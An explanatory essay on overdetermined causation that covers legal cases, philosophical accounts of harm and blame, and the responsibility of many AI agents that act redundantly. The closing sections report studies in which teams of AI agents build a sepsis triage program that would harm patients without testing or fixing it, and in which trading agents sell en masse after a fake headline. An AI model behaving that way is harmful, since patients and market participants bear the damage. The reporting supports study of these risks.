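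The insurers also proposed comparing all the cases inside the area with all those outside, which would nearly always have made the outside cases the dominant cause. The court objected that a business's cover would then depend on how many people had fallen ill elsewhere. The business's losses came from the restrictions as a whole, so no one could say which part was due to local cases. If the insurers had wanted to exclude losses that were also due to cases elsewhere, they could have written that into the policies.

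Insurance law already had examples of costs with more than one sufficient cause. In a 1997 case from New Zealand, the same lawyers defended an insured company director and an uninsured client, and some of their work served both. The Privy Council held that the director's insurance covered this shared work, although the other client's defence would have required it anyway.

Richard Wright, who proposed the NESS test, argues that even a teaspoon of water added to a flood is one of the flood's causes. Otherwise, a flood made up of teaspoons added by a million people would have no cause. In his view, when we excuse someone who adds one teaspoon, we are making a judgment about responsibility, not about causation.

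The UK Supreme Court disagreed. It held that whether one of very many events should count as a cause depends on why we are asking. In an insurance dispute, the court said, that depends on which risks the insurer agreed to cover. So although the court treated each case of illness as a cause, its decision gives only limited support to individualism as a general theory. The third Restatement is closer to Wright's view. It lets a court excuse someone whose contribution was trivial compared with the others, but under a separate rule about liability.

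### A stricter test for a longer sentence

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a drug's contributing role in a death was not enough to trigger a 20-year minimum sentence for the dealer. Federal law set that minimum if death "results from" the use of the drug. Joshua Banka had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he bought from Marcus Burrage. Two experts testified that the heroin contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The trial court had told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage got 20 years.

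The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this part of his conviction, holding that "results from" ordinarily requires but-for causation. In the Court's example, if a baseball team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, it would be surprising to read that the victory resulted from that home run.

That sounds right about one home run, but under a strict but-for test the victory didn't result from any of the other runs either. The team scored five when three would have been enough, so no single run was necessary. The example therefore has the same problem as the 11–0 vote. The court didn't have to resolve it because it was deciding only whether Burrage, who was still guilty of selling the heroin, should receive a longer sentence.

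The court also left open how to treat independently sufficient causes, because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. It gave the example of two attackers who act separately, one stabbing a man and the other shooting him in the head at the same moment. If both wounds are fatal, courts will generally hold the stabber liable for homicide even though the victim would have died from the gunshot anyway.

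Banka's death may not have been overdetermined. One expert thought it would have been much less likely without the heroin, so the heroin may well have been a but-for cause that the prosecution could not prove. The court worried that under a looser test, juries would have to guess how much a drug must contribute, such as whether it must make death 50% more likely or only 5%.

State criminal laws differ. *Burrage* cites a 1991 Arkansas case under a statute that excludes a defendant if the other causes were clearly sufficient and his own act was clearly insufficient. In the river example where 80 kilograms of pollutant kill the fish, this rule would excuse the company that dumped 60 kilograms alongside another company's 100, as the NESS test does. But in the bus example, the NESS test counts all twenty people as causes, while this rule would excuse them all, since each could say that the other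 nineteen were enough.

### Who pays, and how much?

Once a court has decided who is liable, it can divide the loss in two main ways. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from any of the wrongdoers, but can't collect it more than once. Whoever pays can often recover part of the money from the others, which lawyers call contribution. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer owes only a share of the loss.

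Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle together, and either would have broken it. Under joint and several liability, Ned can collect $100 from Suzy, who may then be able to recover $50 from Billy. If Billy has no money, Suzy bears the whole loss. Under proportionate liability with equal shares, she owes only $50, and Ned loses the other $50. Both rules can be applied just as well when it took both rocks to break the bottle. They settle who bears the risk that someone cannot pay, so we can't infer from either rule that Suzy was a whole cause or half of one.

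*Paroline* shows how much the two questions can differ. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse. Two of them showed a girl later known in court as Amy. She had suffered as a child from the abuse, and later from knowing that thousands of people were viewing the images. She asked for nearly $3.4 million for lost income and treatment. Nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller without Paroline, whom she had never heard of.

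One lower court awarded Amy nothing, and another held Paroline liable for the full amount. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the trade in the images as a whole caused Amy's losses, and that "Paroline is a part of that cause". A court should therefore order him to pay part of her losses, in an amount that reflected his relative role and was neither severe nor token. Judges could consider how many other offenders there were, how many images he had, and whether he had distributed them or helped to produce them.

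This is close to collectivism. The majority called it a "legal fiction" to treat someone as a cause when his conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient, though it thought the fiction useful in moderation. But Halpern's "part" does not depend on the size of a contribution, whereas the court tied Paroline's payment to how small his was.

It is also unclear whether Amy's losses were overdetermined. The majority thought her trauma would probably have been less if ten people had seen the images instead of thousands. Each viewer may then have added a little to the harm, too little to measure. Alternatively, beyond some number of viewers, one more may have made no difference. The court's approach does not require it to decide which is true.

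Two dissents disagreed with the amount for opposite reasons. Chief Justice Roberts argued that even if Paroline had contributed to the losses, the statute required proof of how much he had caused, which was impossible. When other courts had ordered people who possessed images of Amy to pay only part of her losses, the amounts ranged from $50 to $530,000. Dividing her losses equally among an estimated 71,000 offenders would have come to about $47 each. Roberts concluded that the law as written allowed no award, and that Congress should change it.

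Justice Sotomayor would have made Paroline liable for all of Amy's losses. For causation, she found it enough that the offenders had together caused losses that would not otherwise have occurred. The statute required restitution for the "full amount of the victim's losses". To reduce the burden on a rich offender, a court could spread the payments over Amy's expected losses, at about $56,000 a year for 60 years, while other offenders' payments reduced what he owed. The majority had objected that Paroline had no practical way to recover money from thousands of other offenders. In 2018, Congress kept the relative-role approach but set a minimum payment of $3,000.

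The same separation appears in the American Law Institute's work on damages. Under section 27, someone whose fire merges with a natural one has still caused the harm, but the section does not settle what he owes. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, discusses a draft of a later section that tries to do so. It also covers cases in which the second cause arrives after the injury but before the trial, and would have produced the same continuing loss:

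| Second cause | At the same moment | Later, before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Another wrongdoer | Both are liable for all or part of the loss | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole continuing loss |
| A natural event | The draft takes no position | The wrongdoer pays only for losses before the natural event |

The draft takes no position on the case where a wrongdoer's fire merges with a natural one, which is the legal version of Halpern's forest fire. It leaves the case open because two principles conflict. A wrongdoer should repair the harm he causes, but damages should not leave the victim better off than she would have been without the wrong. Kohn warns that if the natural cause excuses the wrongdoer, a nursing home that fails to protect a resident from infection could escape liability because another resident, who was not at fault, also exposed her to it.

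Sebok doubts that the other rules are consistent. Suppose a careless cyclist ends the career of a basketball player who would have earned $1 million a year for five years. A year later, just before the trial, a second event occurs that would have ended the player's career anyway. If the event is a disease, the cyclist owes $1 million, but if it is a doctor's malpractice, he owes $5 million. Sebok sees no reason why the cyclist should pay more because somebody else also behaved badly. One possible reason is that the two wrongdoers could otherwise each blame the other, leaving the player uncompensated for four years' lost earnings. The exception in *Anderson* exists for the same reason.

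The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable. A business's liability to the injured person isn't reduced if someone else's act contributed to the damage.

Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But courts must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. They must also presume it if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. Businesses can rebut both presumptions.

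These presumptions help claimants deal with uncertainty, as the rule in *Summers* does. They don't settle cases where two defective products are each known to have been enough to cause the damage alone. The directive doesn't define causation, so national law determines whether a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the other product would have caused the same damage.

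## Can someone be to blame for a harm that would have happened anyway?

Each of two riflemen who shoot a prisoner at the same moment can plead that the man would have died anyway. Courts usually reject this defence by making an exception to the but-for test. As a moral argument, it has three premises:

- The prisoner would have died whatever this rifleman did.
- An act harms someone only if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been.
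- A person is to blame for a harm only if his own act did the harm.

It follows that neither man is to blame for the death. Few philosophers accept this conclusion, but those who reject it disagree about which premise is false. Even a rifleman who misses acts wrongly by shooting, so the hard question is whether each man can also be to blame for the death.

### Might the act have made a difference?

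People rarely know for certain that a harm will happen whatever they do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses this point to defend voting. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election. There were about two hundred million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit per American of that candidate winning. For someone who cares about everyone equally, voting is worthwhile if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

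The philosopher Shelly Kagan extended this reasoning in 2011 to other cases where no single act seems to matter. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so each purchase causes one chicken's death on average. Kagan thought all such cases must contain a trigger of some kind.

Julia Nefsky objected that some contributions may have no chance of making the difference. In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they inflict severe pain. If there is no sharp boundary between mild and severe pain, there may be no single press that moves a victim from one to the other, and so no chance that a particular torturer's press will do so.

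Parfit thinks pain can get worse without the victim noticing, in which case each torturer slightly worsens the pain of a thousand people. But he knows many people disagree, so he prefers to condemn the torturers for what they do together.

The appeal to expected effects also fails for the riflemen if each knows that the other will fire a fatal shot, because the expected effect of his shot is then zero. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the other gun will jam, the expected effect is still only 0.1 additional deaths. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame gives a better result, because it averages degrees of responsibility instead of differences to the outcome. In this case it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55, and it would still be 1/2 if the other gun were certain to work.

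### Harming someone together

In Parfit's version of the case, X and Y shoot the prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts that neither rifleman harms the prisoner, but argues that each still acts wrongly because his act is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

Parfit rejects dividing a harm into shares, such as half for each shooter, because this leads to bad decisions. Suppose four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety, and four are ready to go. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If all five rescuers get equal credit, joining seems to save twenty lives, so she should join and let the ten die. If instead only three others are available, her share for joining is 25 lives, so she should leave the hundred miners to die if she can save fifty people elsewhere. Shares that add up to one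 might still be useful for dividing a fine.

Parfit's alternative needs a rule for who belongs to the group. The victim would have survived if X and Y had both acted differently, but also if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit excludes Astaire by defining the people who together harm someone as the smallest group whose acting differently would have prevented the harm. The minimality condition in the Halpern–Pearl definitions similarly excludes a sneeze from the cause of a fire. For the two shooters, Parfit's group is the same as the conjunctive cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

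The two rules differ when there is more than one such group. If five people stand on the platform, at least two would have to stay away for the rescue to fail, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group. Parfit recognises that his rule needs an addition here, while the modified definition gives ten conjunctive causes, with each rescuer in four of them.

A group can also be minimal without being the smallest. In the earlier example of a river polluted by one large company and two small ones, the fish would have lived without the large company's pollution. That company alone is the smallest group, so Parfit's rule leaves out the small ones. Under the modified definition, the two small companies together are a second cause, because the fish would have lived if both had not polluted, but would still have died if only one of them had not.

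Parfit's rule works less well when one person responds to another. In one of his examples, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the victim at once and painlessly. Y does so because the victim is about to die anyway. Y would not have acted without the poison, so X alone is the smallest group whose acting differently would have saved the victim. Parfit concludes that Y does nothing wrong, which seems right.

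But the same rule excuses riflemen who fire because their captain signals and shoots. If the captain had done neither, nobody would have fired, so he alone is the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The riflemen are therefore left out of the group that harmed the prisoner, even though they have no justification like Y's. The modified definition can include them if the model separates the captain's signal from his shot. Separating the two doesn't help under Parfit's rule, because there we imagine everything a person did changing at once.

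Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, finds a gap in the idea that the two shots harm the victim together. Parfit tests one shot by asking what would have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same as far as possible. If we test the pair the same way, the closest alternative may be that only one man shoots and the victim still dies. In that case, the pair doesn't harm him either by this test. Parfit can avoid this result by changing both shots at once, as the modified definition does. He has good reason to do so, since changing only one shot tests that shot and not the pair.

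Petersson thinks each shot is wrong because it starts a process tending towards the victim's death, and that belonging to a set of shots adds nothing to its wrongness. This explains well why shooting is wrong, but it applies equally to a shot that the wind blows off course, so it doesn't by itself explain why the shooter is to blame for the death.

### Do surplus voters deserve credit?

Another reply is that each contributor caused the outcome even though none made a difference. Alvin Goldman defended this view of elections in 1999 with a model that treats votes rather like forces pushing in different directions. According to Sartorio's *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004), Goldman counts everyone who voted for a bad candidate as a cause of the victory, however large the majority. Someone who could have voted for the better candidate but stayed at home is also a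 cause, though a somewhat lesser one. Since we should avoid causing harm, Goldman concludes that we have a moral reason to vote even when our votes won't change the result.

One objection is that votes counted after the winner has reached a majority come too late to be causes, like Billy's rock arriving after the bottle has shattered. Goldman replies that elections give all votes the same standing, regardless of their order. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* (Nick 2021) combines this reply with the NESS test to count everyone who voted for the winner as a cause of the win.

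Nick accepts that if officials declared a winner as soon as someone reached a majority, later votes would not be causes. Those voters could still be to blame for taking a risk, because they could not have known that their votes would come too late. A larger majority may also embolden a bad politician, so a surplus vote can make a difference even if it doesn't change who wins.

Goldman's claim about people who stay at home is harder to assess. Sartorio imagines an election with a hundred potential voters, in which Bad beats Good 30–20 and the other fifty, who would all have voted for Good, abstain. If a tie goes to Bad, Good needed eleven more votes to win, so any eleven abstainers form a conjunctive cause of Bad's victory under the modified definition.

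Each abstainer also belongs to smaller causes that include people who voted for Bad. If five of Bad's supporters had switched and one abstainer had voted, Good would have won 26–25. If six of Bad's supporters had switched, Good would have won 26–24. For abstainers and Bad's supporters alike, the smallest cause that includes them has six members, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If a tie had been enough to deny Bad the victory, Bad's supporters would have 1/5 and the abstainers would still have 1/6. That fits Goldman's ranking, but it is hard to believe that an abstainer's relative responsibility depends on the rule for ties.

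### Responsibility without causation

Sartorio denies that an abstainer in such an election is a cause, but thinks the abstainer can still be responsible. Her main example is a chemical plant that will explode unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other. Each keeps reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version, a machine is supposed to press the other button, but it jams.

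Her argument compares the two versions:

1. When both workers ignore their buttons, each is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise, each one's wrongdoing would excuse the other.
2. When the other button jams, the worker's failure to press hers does not cause the explosion. If it did, someone who fails to swim out to a drowning child would cause the child's death even if sharks would have stopped any rescue.
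3. Whether a person or a machine controls the other button cannot affect what the worker's own failure causes.
4. So when both workers ignore their buttons, neither one's failure causes the explosion, but each worker is responsible for it.

On Sartorio's view, the explosion happened because the workers didn't *both* press their buttons. That would have been true even if only one of them had failed to press. Each is responsible for this joint failure, and therefore for the explosion it caused. Similarly, each abstainer is responsible for Good's failure to get eleven more votes from the people who stayed at home.

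Petersson raises a problem for disjunctive causes of this kind. If "X shot or Y shot" is what harmed the victim, we still need to know who made that statement true. Either man's shot was enough to do so, so the same overdetermination problem arises again. Sartorio can reply that her principle requires a causal link only for outcomes such as explosions, so the workers can be responsible for their joint failure without having caused it. But then the claim that each worker is responsible for it rests on the idea that two wrongs can't excuse each other, not on causation.

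Sartorio also thinks that the worker is not responsible for the explosion if the other button jams. The law leaves open the parallel question about a wrongdoer's fire that merges with a natural one. She regards the jam as luck that relieves the worker of responsibility, but leaves the explanation to a theory of moral luck. She allows that someone who rejects moral luck could hold the worker responsible in both versions of the case.

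Her argument is also a weaker objection to individualism than it seems, because it concerns failures to act. No process connects an unpressed button to the explosion, whereas a rifleman's bullet reaches the prisoner. Someone who follows Schaffer in relying on complete processes can therefore accept everything Sartorio says about the buttons and still count each shot as a cause.

### Can we define harm in terms of causes?

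The premise that harm must leave someone worse off has trouble with preemption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack left him no worse off, since the cannonball would have killed him anyway, but it plainly harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, therefore replace the comparison with a test of actual causation. They assign each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and choose a default utility for comparison. An event harms the person if:

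- the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default; and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

The causal part of the analysis uses the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. In Batman's case, we hold "the cannonball kills him" at its actual value of 0 and remove the heart attack. Batman then lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

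To apply the same test to the two riflemen, we assign the prisoner's death a utility of 0 and his survival a utility of 1, which is also the default utility.

1. The prisoner dies, so his utility is below the default.
2. He still dies if we remove only one shot, so neither shot by itself caused his death rather than his survival. Neither shot harmed him.
3. The two shots form a conjunctive cause of his death rather than his survival, so together they harmed him.

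This is Parfit's verdict. The definition corrects the but-for test in Batman's case but gives the same result as that test for each rifleman. Beckers and colleagues note that most of what they say also works with other definitions of causation. If we use the updated definition or the NESS test instead, each shot harms the prisoner by itself. The disagreement between individualists and collectivists therefore also affects the definition of harm.

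The causal definition departs from Parfit in his poisoning cases. Suppose again that X has given the victim a slow, painful poison and that Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect:

| Case | Who harms the victim, according to Parfit? | Who harms him under the causal definition? |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y fire fatal shots at once | X and Y together | X and Y together |
| Y would have killed him with or without the poison | X and Y together | Y, but not strictly |
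| Y kills him only because of the poison | X | X strictly; Y, but not strictly |

Y's act counts as a harm because X's poison did not actually kill the victim, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Y's act, the victim lives. The harm is not strict, because without Y's act the poison would in fact have killed him painfully. If Y would have killed the victim even without the poison, X did not harm him, although X tried to.

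Lang summarises a later version that measures how much harm an event does. The harm is the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better outcome, minus the utility of what actually happened. An event that did not cause the outcome does no harm. If Jane and Julie each give Bob half a deadly dose of poison, each does 1 unit of harm, which is the whole loss of his life. If each gives him a full dose, neither does any harm by herself, although together they do 1 unit. As with degrees of responsibility, the harm attributed to each woman falls when both give more poison.

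Whether someone is harmed also depends on the default. Lang reports a proposal by Halpern and Spencer van Koevering to set it at the person's utility in the worst of the most normal situations. If "normal" means usual, polluters could count as harming no one, even together. Where companies regularly dump enough to kill the fish twice over, dead fish are normal, so someone who fishes there for a living is no worse off than the default. We can avoid this by taking "normal" to mean permitted, so that illegal dumping doesn't lower the default.

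Richens, Beard and Thompson object in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that the causal definition is too permissive, because an event can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. In one of their examples, Batman decides not to give Robin his golf clubs, and a thief robs Robin. She would have left him alone if he had been holding a club. Under the causal definition, Batman's decision harmed Robin. Beckers and colleagues accept this result because they regard harm as morally neutral, in the sense that a forest fire can harm people without anyone blaming it.

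If someone can do harm without being to blame, we can't assume that a rifleman who did no harm by himself is blameless.

### Is it enough to be part of the cause?

On the modified definition, the group caused the harm, as Parfit's account requires, and each member is causally linked to the outcome, as Goldman's requires. We could therefore revise the last premise of the no-difference argument to say that a person is to blame for a harm only if his act was a cause of it *or part of one*. Each rifleman meets this condition, even if neither harmed the prisoner by himself. Sartorio's two workers also meet it, because their failures to press the buttons form a conjunctive cause of the explosion, so under the revised premise they are no longer an example of responsibility without a causal connection.

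However, the condition is easy to meet. When the other button jams, the worker's failure is also part of a cause that includes the jam. The failure to swim out to the child is likewise part of a cause that includes the presence of the sharks.

In a more extreme example from Sartorio, she did not carry an umbrella to work in Wisconsin, and the next day a friend's plant died in Argentina. A man named Larry was not disposed to fly to Argentina and water the plant if she carried an umbrella. The plant would have lived if she had carried one and Larry had been so disposed, but neither change alone would have saved it. If the model includes Larry's disposition, her not carrying an umbrella is part of a cause of the plant's death, and the minimality condition that excludes Fred Astaire from the shooting does not exclude it.

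We can leave Larry's disposition out of the model, or disregard it as too abnormal. But the equations for the plant's death and the prisoner's death have the same form. To blame a rifleman and not the woman without an umbrella, we also have to consider what each of them knew and was trying to do.

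## What follows when many AI systems produce a harm redundantly?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as placing orders on a stock exchange. Many agents acting in the same market can overdetermine a harm, just as riflemen can. Suppose ten firms each run a trading agent that holds the same stock. Nine of the agents sell at the same moment and the price crashes, although four sales would have been enough to cause the crash.

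This is a threshold model with t = 4 and m = 9. No sale is a but-for cause, because the other eight would still have crashed the price. To prevent the crash, at least six of the nine sellers would have had to keep their stock. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, each cause therefore consists of six sales, and there are 84 such groups, none of which includes the agent that didn't sell. Each sale belongs to 56 of them and has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

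If five of the nine firms had used more cautious agents, the price would still have crashed, but if six had, it would not have. Knowing that it takes six is useful whether or not we call each sale a cause.

### When one agent responds to another

So far we have assumed that the agents act independently. To see what happens when they don't, take two agents, A and B, either of which can crash the price by selling. The equation for the crash is always "A sells or B sells", but B's own equation can vary:

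| Pattern | When does B sell? | Who sells? | Cause under the modified definition | Causes under the earlier definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Whatever A does | A and B | The two sales together | Each sale |
| Backup | Only if A doesn't | A | A's sale | A's sale |
| Copying | Only if A does | A and B | A's sale | Each sale |

The backup pattern is a case of preemption, so A's sale is a cause by itself, like Suzy's throw. The firm that runs A can't escape responsibility by pointing out that another agent was ready to do the same thing.

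The copying pattern is like the case of the captain who shoots along with his obedient riflemen. A's sale is a but-for cause. B's sale is not part of any cause under the modified definition, though it is a cause under the earlier ones.

This is a problem for using the modified definition to assign liability. A firm could remove its agent from the causes of a crash by making it copy a competitor's agent, even though the firm's agent would still place the same order with the same effect on the price.

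As with the captain, if the model separates A's signal to B from A's direct effect on the price, B's sale is again part of a conjunctive cause.

The result also depends on A's sale being enough by itself. Suppose that five of the nine sellers copy a sixth, the leader, and the other three act independently. Without the leader's sale, only three sales would have occurred, so the leader's sale is a but-for cause. But one sale can't crash the price. If the leader sells and we remove any six of the other eight sales, only three remain, so those six sales together are also a cause. The leader's sale then has a degree of responsibility of 1, and each copier's sale has 1/6.

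### When several agents run the same model

Agents can also act alike because they run the same model. Suppose six of the nine sellers run model P and three run model Q, and the two models come from different developers. We can add a variable for each model's disposition to sell in these conditions and let each agent's sale depend on its model's disposition.

If P had not been disposed to sell, only the three agents running Q would have sold, and the price would have held. P's disposition is therefore a but-for cause, but Q's is not, because the six agents running P would have crashed the price anyway. If Q had not been disposed to sell and three of P's six agents had also kept their stock, only three agents would have sold, and the price would have held. Q's disposition is therefore part of a four-member cause, and there are 20 ways to choose the other three members.

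Under Halpern's formula for parts of causes, P's disposition has a degree of responsibility of 1 and Q's has 1/4. Each sale by an agent running Q stays at 1/6. Each sale by an agent running P rises from 1/6 to 1/4, even though the agent did nothing different, because the sale now belongs to some of the four-member causes.

In this example, a model's disposition is a but-for cause if the agents running other models are too few to crash the price. A single customer's choice of model can determine whether they are. If one firm had switched from P to Q, four agents would have run Q, and their sales would have been enough to crash the price. P's disposition would then have been only part of a cause, and the other part could have been any one of the four sales by agents running Q.

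This suggests that we should look beyond individual agents to the people who control several of them. P's developer could have prevented the original crash by changing one model, and a firm that ran six of the sellers could have prevented it whichever models it used. A firm with only one agent could not have prevented it alone.

P's developer isn't necessarily the most to blame, because the firms may have written the instructions that led their agents to sell, and the developer may not have known how many of its customers held the stock. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what each party should have expected. A developer that supplies most of a market has more reason than its customers to expect many agents to sell at once.

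In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) use an example to show that whether one party can prevent a harm depends on which decisions it controls. Three factories stand among three lakes, and each must dump its waste into one of the two lakes next to it. They choose in turn, and if two choose the same lake, its fish die. A company that controls the second and third factories can save all the fish whatever the first factory does. If it controls the first and second instead, it can't always save them. Similarly, changing P would have been enough to prevent the crash, but changing Q would not.

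### Prices that respond to sales

In a real market, sales lower the price and a lower price triggers more sales. The equations in these models can't contain loops like this. The usual solution is to use separate variables for each moment, such as the price at 10:00, the sales at 10:01 and the price at 10:02. Halpern mentions doing the same for the bottle, with a separate variable for whether it has shattered by each moment.

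Suppose A makes a small sale at 10:00, which lowers the price slightly. At 10:01, A and B both respond with large sales, either of which would cause a crash alone. A's small sale is a but-for cause, since neither large sale would have happened without it. The two large sales are a cause only when taken together. A has therefore made one sale that is a cause by itself and another that is only part of a cause, so we have to ask which actions caused the crash, not just which agents did.

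Adding times to a model makes it large. If ten agents can each trade at two moments, the model needs 20 variables for their sales alone. Woydt and colleagues' method lists every cause, but they demonstrated it on models with up to 15 variables. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a method that can handle larger models by sampling which variables to change and which to hold fixed, then scoring each candidate cause. But sampling can miss a dependence that appears only under a rare combination of changes.

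### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Overdetermination is more likely if agents tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and many AI agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

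Models' errors are correlated in forecasting as well as on exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how to interpret such results. Models may agree simply because some questions are hard for all of them. When the researchers accounted for difficulty, much of the extra agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But the same method also found little extra agreement among OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. If all the models in a sample make the same mistake, the method classifies the question as hard, so it can miss the similarity it is meant to measure.

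The reason the agents agreed may not matter when deciding what caused a particular crash. If nine agents sold independently and four sales were enough, the crash was overdetermined whether they shared a flaw or faced a hard decision. The reason does matter for predicting the next crash and for deciding whether to count a shared model as a possible cause.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) has almost the same structure as the trading example. Each of nine agents sends a request to resource A or B, or waits, and the group completes all eight jobs only if at least six requests go to A and at least two go to B. When all nine agents ran a model called Sol and saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A and completed only six jobs. Those groups would have completed all eight if any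 two agents had switched to B, but one agent switching would not have been enough. The failure to complete all eight jobs therefore has 36 conjunctive causes, one for each pair of agents.

When the agents in each group instead saw nine different numbers, they chose A in 158 of 216 requests, compared with 160 before. Yet nine groups now completed every job, whereas none had previously. So we can't tell how redundant a group's behaviour will be just from how often its agents make each choice.

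### Evidence from markets

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents may not cancel out their errors. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error of N agents is then:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of their trades not explained by the gap between the stock's price and its true value. They estimated that averaging over more models, however many, could reduce the variance of this part from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010. More capable models behaved more alike, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. Models P and Q may therefore be less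 independent than expected of models from different developers.

Similar behavior among AI systems isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, replacing random traders with language models kept the price closer to the stock's true value. But when every agent read commentary claiming that the value estimates were 25–30% too high, prices became much less accurate. With only language models trading, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders.

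Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that three language models each sold their whole position after reading one fake headline. The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved the same way, and the headline crashed the market in every run. If 399 agents would also have crashed the market, which seems likely, no single sale was a but-for cause. The headline was a but-for cause because, like the captain's order to the riflemen, it led all the agents to act.

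They also simulated a crash without a fake headline. Agents that sold when prices fell deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%. A crash can be larger or smaller, so each agent may have made it slightly worse even if no single agent determined whether it happened.

It is less clear how trading agents behave in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents followed the crowd less than people did. None of the studies it reviews measured this kind of herding among agents in live markets.

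Correlated behaviour also doesn't have to produce overdetermination. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random. The similarity between the models makes this outcome more common. But an applicant gets no interviews only if all 20 firms reject her, so each rejection is a but-for cause of the outcome, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

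Pricing software can have the same structure. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations which found that where two firms competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If a particular price rise required both firms' software, each firm's decision to adopt it was a but-for cause. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites growing evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices, including a study of the US rental market. With hundreds of landlords, prices might stay high even if one stopped using the software, in which case the harm would be overdetermined.

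### When every agent in a team could have helped

A team of AI agents can fail even when each agent would have behaved well alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model from Anthropic.

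With the most capable model tested, Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models.

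Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points, which fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, so the behaviours explained 84% of the gap. The explanation worked less well for the recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

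The case of the eight coders differs from the trading crash. If any one of them could have fixed the program and none did, each has a formal degree of responsibility of 1, as each bystander does when one helper would have been enough. The agents nevertheless behaved as if responsibility were spread thinly among them.

Appointing one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, and having the project manager write a safety document usually brought the teams close to the single agents. Reviewing each other's work and talking in a group chat did not reliably help. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) reaches a similar remedy through formal analysis. It uses "diffusion of responsibility" for outcomes that several agents are each responsible for, and proves that two agents can avoid this only if one of them makes the decision alone.

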